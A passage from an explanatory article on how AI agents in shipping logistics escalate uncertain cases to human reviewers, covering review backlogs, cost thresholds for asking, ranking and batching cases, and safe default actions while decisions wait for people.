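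Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blame the way developers score agents. Most benchmarks give full marks for a lucky guess and none for a sensible question, which rewards agents for going ahead without asking. The tests in *Helicase*, for example, count a refusal on the simplest questions as a wrong answer, although the paper also reports refusal rates separately.

### When staff cannot review every escalation

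Good escalation rules can still fail when they produce more cases than staff can review. If a company handles 10,000 shipments a day and its agent escalates 3% of them, staff get 300 cases, which is manageable for a team that can review 400 a day. If a port strike raises the share to 25%, the team gets 2,500 cases and falls another 2,100 behind each day.

After three such days the backlog is 6,300 cases. If escalations return to 300 a day, the team can work through only 100 backlogged cases a day. Clearing them all would take 63 days, and by then most of the decisions would no longer be useful.

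The backlog also changes the cost rule. After the first day, a new case waits more than five days if staff take cases in the order they arrive. At $150 a day, five days of waiting and a $20 review cost $770, so the agent should ask only if its chance of error is above 38.5%. A threshold chosen in a calm week is therefore too low in a crisis, unless the company can add reviewers.

One remedy is to rank the cases by a measure the company chooses, so that staff see the most useful ones first. The table is based on the assumption that a review removes the error.

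| Case | Chance of error | Cost of error | Expected saving | Review time | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear consignee name | 60% | $300 | $180 | 2 minutes | $90 |
| Possible undeclared batteries | 5% | $40,000 | $2,000 | 25 minutes | $80 |
| Rolled container, cause unknown | 30% | $2,000 | $600 | 10 minutes | $60 |

The batteries rank last by chance of error but first by expected saving. If staff time is short, saving per minute is the better measure, and it puts the consignee's name first. Deadlines also matter, because reviewing a case after the carrier's cut-off is useless. All three rankings depend on the estimated chance of error, so it is sensible to reserve some of the team's time for cases picked at random.

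Many escalations in a disruption need the same decision, so staff can handle them in groups. Suppose 2,000 of the 2,500 cases come from one port closure, and staff can sort them into eight groups by where the container is and when the customer needs it. At half an hour per group, the eight decisions would take four hours. Deciding each of the 2,000 cases separately, at six minutes per container, would take 200 hours. The team would still have 500 other cases and fall at least 100 behind, compared with 2,100 if it handled every case separately.

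A wrong decision about a group affects about 250 containers instead of one. Staff can limit the damage by applying each decision to a few containers first. They also have to check that the chosen ship has room for the whole group.

When a case is waiting for a person, the agent needs a safe default to follow if nobody answers in time. For a rolled container, it could keep the existing booking and reserve space on another ship that it can cancel without charge. After a tariff change, it could send the freight price at once and mark the duty as unconfirmed. These defaults leave the decision open until a person can make it.

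An agent's decision to do nothing is often expensive. In the *STOCKTAKE* simulation, an agent that stopped ordering while a port was congested was out of stock for weeks. A container that misses its cut-off because its case is still waiting for a person to review it usually has to take a later sailing, just as it would if the carrier had rolled it.

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of booking the wrong port, which would cost $2,000, and no reviewer is free before the cut-off. Booking has an expected cost of $400. If missing the sailing costs $900, the agent should book and flag the booking for a later check, even though it would have to ask under the ordinary rule. If the agent is instead unsure whether the container holds undeclared batteries, it should let the container miss the sailing, because a wrong guess could start a fire at sea.
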